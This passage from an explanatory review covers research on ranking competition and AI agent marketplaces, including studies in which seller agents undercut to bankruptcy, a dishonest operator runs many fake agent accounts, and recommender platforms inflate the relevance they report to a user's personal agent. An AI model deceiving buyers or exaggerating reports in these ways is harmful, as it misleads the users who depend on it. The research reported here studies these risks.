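Platforms can discourage copying by diversifying their results, but this can make the competition less stable. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) mathematically analyzes two common diversification methods. One favours pages on aspects of the query that higher-ranked pages haven't covered, and the other favours pages that differ from those above them.

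If half of the people who search for "boots" want hiking boots and half want rain boots, every publisher under the coverage method does best by writing the same page, half about each. If the groups are unequal and there are at least three publishers, there may be no stable outcome. Under the novelty method, an exact copy of a higher-ranked page earns nothing, so the pages in any stable outcome must differ. Two publishers can always reach a stable outcome, but with three, one may not exist, and the publishers may keep rewriting their pages.

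Reinman and colleagues propose filling each position with the page that adds most to what the reader has already seen. They prove that this rule always has a stable outcome, in which one publisher writes the best page, the next writes the best addition to it, and so on. The pages also differ under the novelty measure, but under the coverage measure they are still identical when the groups are equal.

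The proof assumes that publishers know the ranking rule, compete for one query, and earn exactly what their page is worth to the reader. But a site funded by advertising earns money from visits even when they don't help the reader. Publishers could also reword a copied page until the software classifies it as new.

### Choosing what the others copy

Publishers who can't see the ranking rule copy the page at the top, so a platform can influence them by choosing that page. In *Driving the Herd*, Goren and colleagues (2021) ran 240 five-round contests with 100 students. In 150 of them, the researchers put a page of their own at the top regardless of its score.

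The students imitated the planted pages. When the planted pages averaged 30 words, the students sharply shortened their own, which had started from an example of about 130 words. When the planted page avoided the words in the query, the students removed those words from theirs, although they knew that search engines look for them. Some planted pages didn't answer the query, such as one about pirates for a query about the history of Barbados. In those contests, the students' own pages became much less relevant.

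The effects on length and wording had begun to fade by the fifth round, probably because students noticed that copying didn't improve their rank. In 60 other contests, the researchers instead changed the ranking rule to favour one subtopic. This moved the students' pages towards that subtopic more strongly, and the pages ended up about as relevant to the query as they began. The new rule rewarded the change, so the students had no reason to reverse it.

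None of the contests was designed to make pages more accurate. A platform could put an accurate description at the top, and agents that copy the most popular descriptions, as Tang and colleagues' Gemini sellers did, might spread it. Meanwhile, readers would see a top result that hadn't earned its position. Goren and colleagues also warn that a publisher who wins the top position could steer rivals in the same way, and that language models make it easier to write pages suited to this.

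### Admitting better-behaved agents

A marketplace could also restrict which agents may trade. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested whether instructions or training improve agents' behaviour in two simulated markets.

In the first simulation, five firms sold the same product, which cost them $1 a unit, for a year. Each customer compared several firms' prices and bought from the cheapest. Unlike the agents that learned to keep prices high, these tended to price too low. When customers compared three firms, 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt, typically after undercutting each other to below cost. The figure was 67% for GPT 5.4 and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

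Telling firms to price above cost and ignore rivals' price cuts helped when customers saw few prices. But when customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms still failed, even if every firm had this instruction. Karten and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.5 9B, with reinforcement learning. With firms run by the trained model in the market, 68% of the untrained firms survived, up from none, and prices settled near $2.

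In the second market, twelve accounts sold used cars, and one dishonest operator ran up to nine of them, each with its own writing style. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the operator replaced it with a new one that started at 0.8. The fake accounts took less than 5% of revenue when there were three of them and 10% to 17% when there were nine. Telling buyers to be sceptical cut the operator's share by about 30% when it had six accounts. Training raised a buyer's detection rate only from 88% to 92%.

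A supplier with a bad delivery record can also return under a new name, which would make these records less useful. Starting every newcomer with a low rating would prevent this but would also hold back honest newcomers.

The trained model scored 0.79 on the researchers' measure of market health, the best of 20 models, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60. The measure rewards survival, steady prices and profit but leaves out how much customers pay. A cartel could therefore score well in the first market, and an instruction to ignore rivals' price cuts could help create one. The trained agents also faced fixed opponents that never learned to exploit them. A platform would have to require approved agents, because an owner who profits from undercutting or lying has no reason to choose one. Simple instructions to be honest also depend on the owner's willingness to give them.

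### Does the platform want the race to end?

The platform may profit from the race. In Tullock's contest, ten sellers spent $90 competing for $100. The platform gets none of that money if they spend it on writing pages, but all of it if they spend it on advertising. Reducing *r* from 1 to one half would halve that advertising revenue. A platform therefore has more reason to weaken competition in its unpaid results than in its ad auctions.

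Platforms that sell advertising earn more when people stay longer. Ranking by quality would serve users best in Immorlica and colleagues' model, but a platform might lose engagement by adopting it. A platform has a clear reason to fight gaming of its rankings only when the gaming drives users or advertisers away.

The changes that platforms have made fit this account, because they served the platform as well as, or instead of, its users. YouTube replaced clicks with watch time, and viewing time rose. Google removes spam that would annoy searchers. Its ad exchange tells bidders the lowest winning bid, which raised bids in simulations. The studies above didn't test their designs on a working platform, so they can't show how the designs would affect its revenue.

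Competition between platforms might give them a stronger motive. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, model a personal agent that asks several platforms for a recommendation and picks one. Each platform can exaggerate at no cost:

reported relevance = true relevance + λ × (1 − true relevance)

If a product's true relevance is 0.6 and the platform chooses a λ of one half, the platform reports 0.8. When the personal agent believes these reports, there is an equilibrium in which the platforms join the same kind of race as the sellers, with every platform reporting 1 and the agent choosing at random.

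The agent can protect its user by tracking how much each platform exaggerates. After each purchase, it compares the platform's report with the result, and it subtracts that platform's usual exaggeration from later reports. Steady exaggeration is easy to correct, so the platforms don't have to become honest. Zheng and colleagues prove that if accurate comparison is valuable enough, exaggeration doesn't vary too much, and there are enough purchases, users do at least as well on average as they would by staying with their original platform. The number of purchases that guarantees this grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

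In a simulated market with 16 platforms, users who kept such records gained an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with staying on their original platform. They were worse off on average after 64 purchases, and about a third were still worse off after 4,096. In a market built from Amazon product data, the records again helped, but users didn't clearly do better than if they had stayed. The average gain became positive when the researchers estimated satisfaction from product ratings instead of how well a product matched the query. Competition between platforms therefore helps users only under certain conditions, and the simulations don't show how often real markets meet them.

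Slow learning is a practical problem because few people buy a product such as boots very often. In a smaller test, a clear benefit appeared after 128 purchases, although the theorem guaranteed one only after 1,465. Agents could learn faster by pooling their users' records, but platforms could then try to plant false ones.
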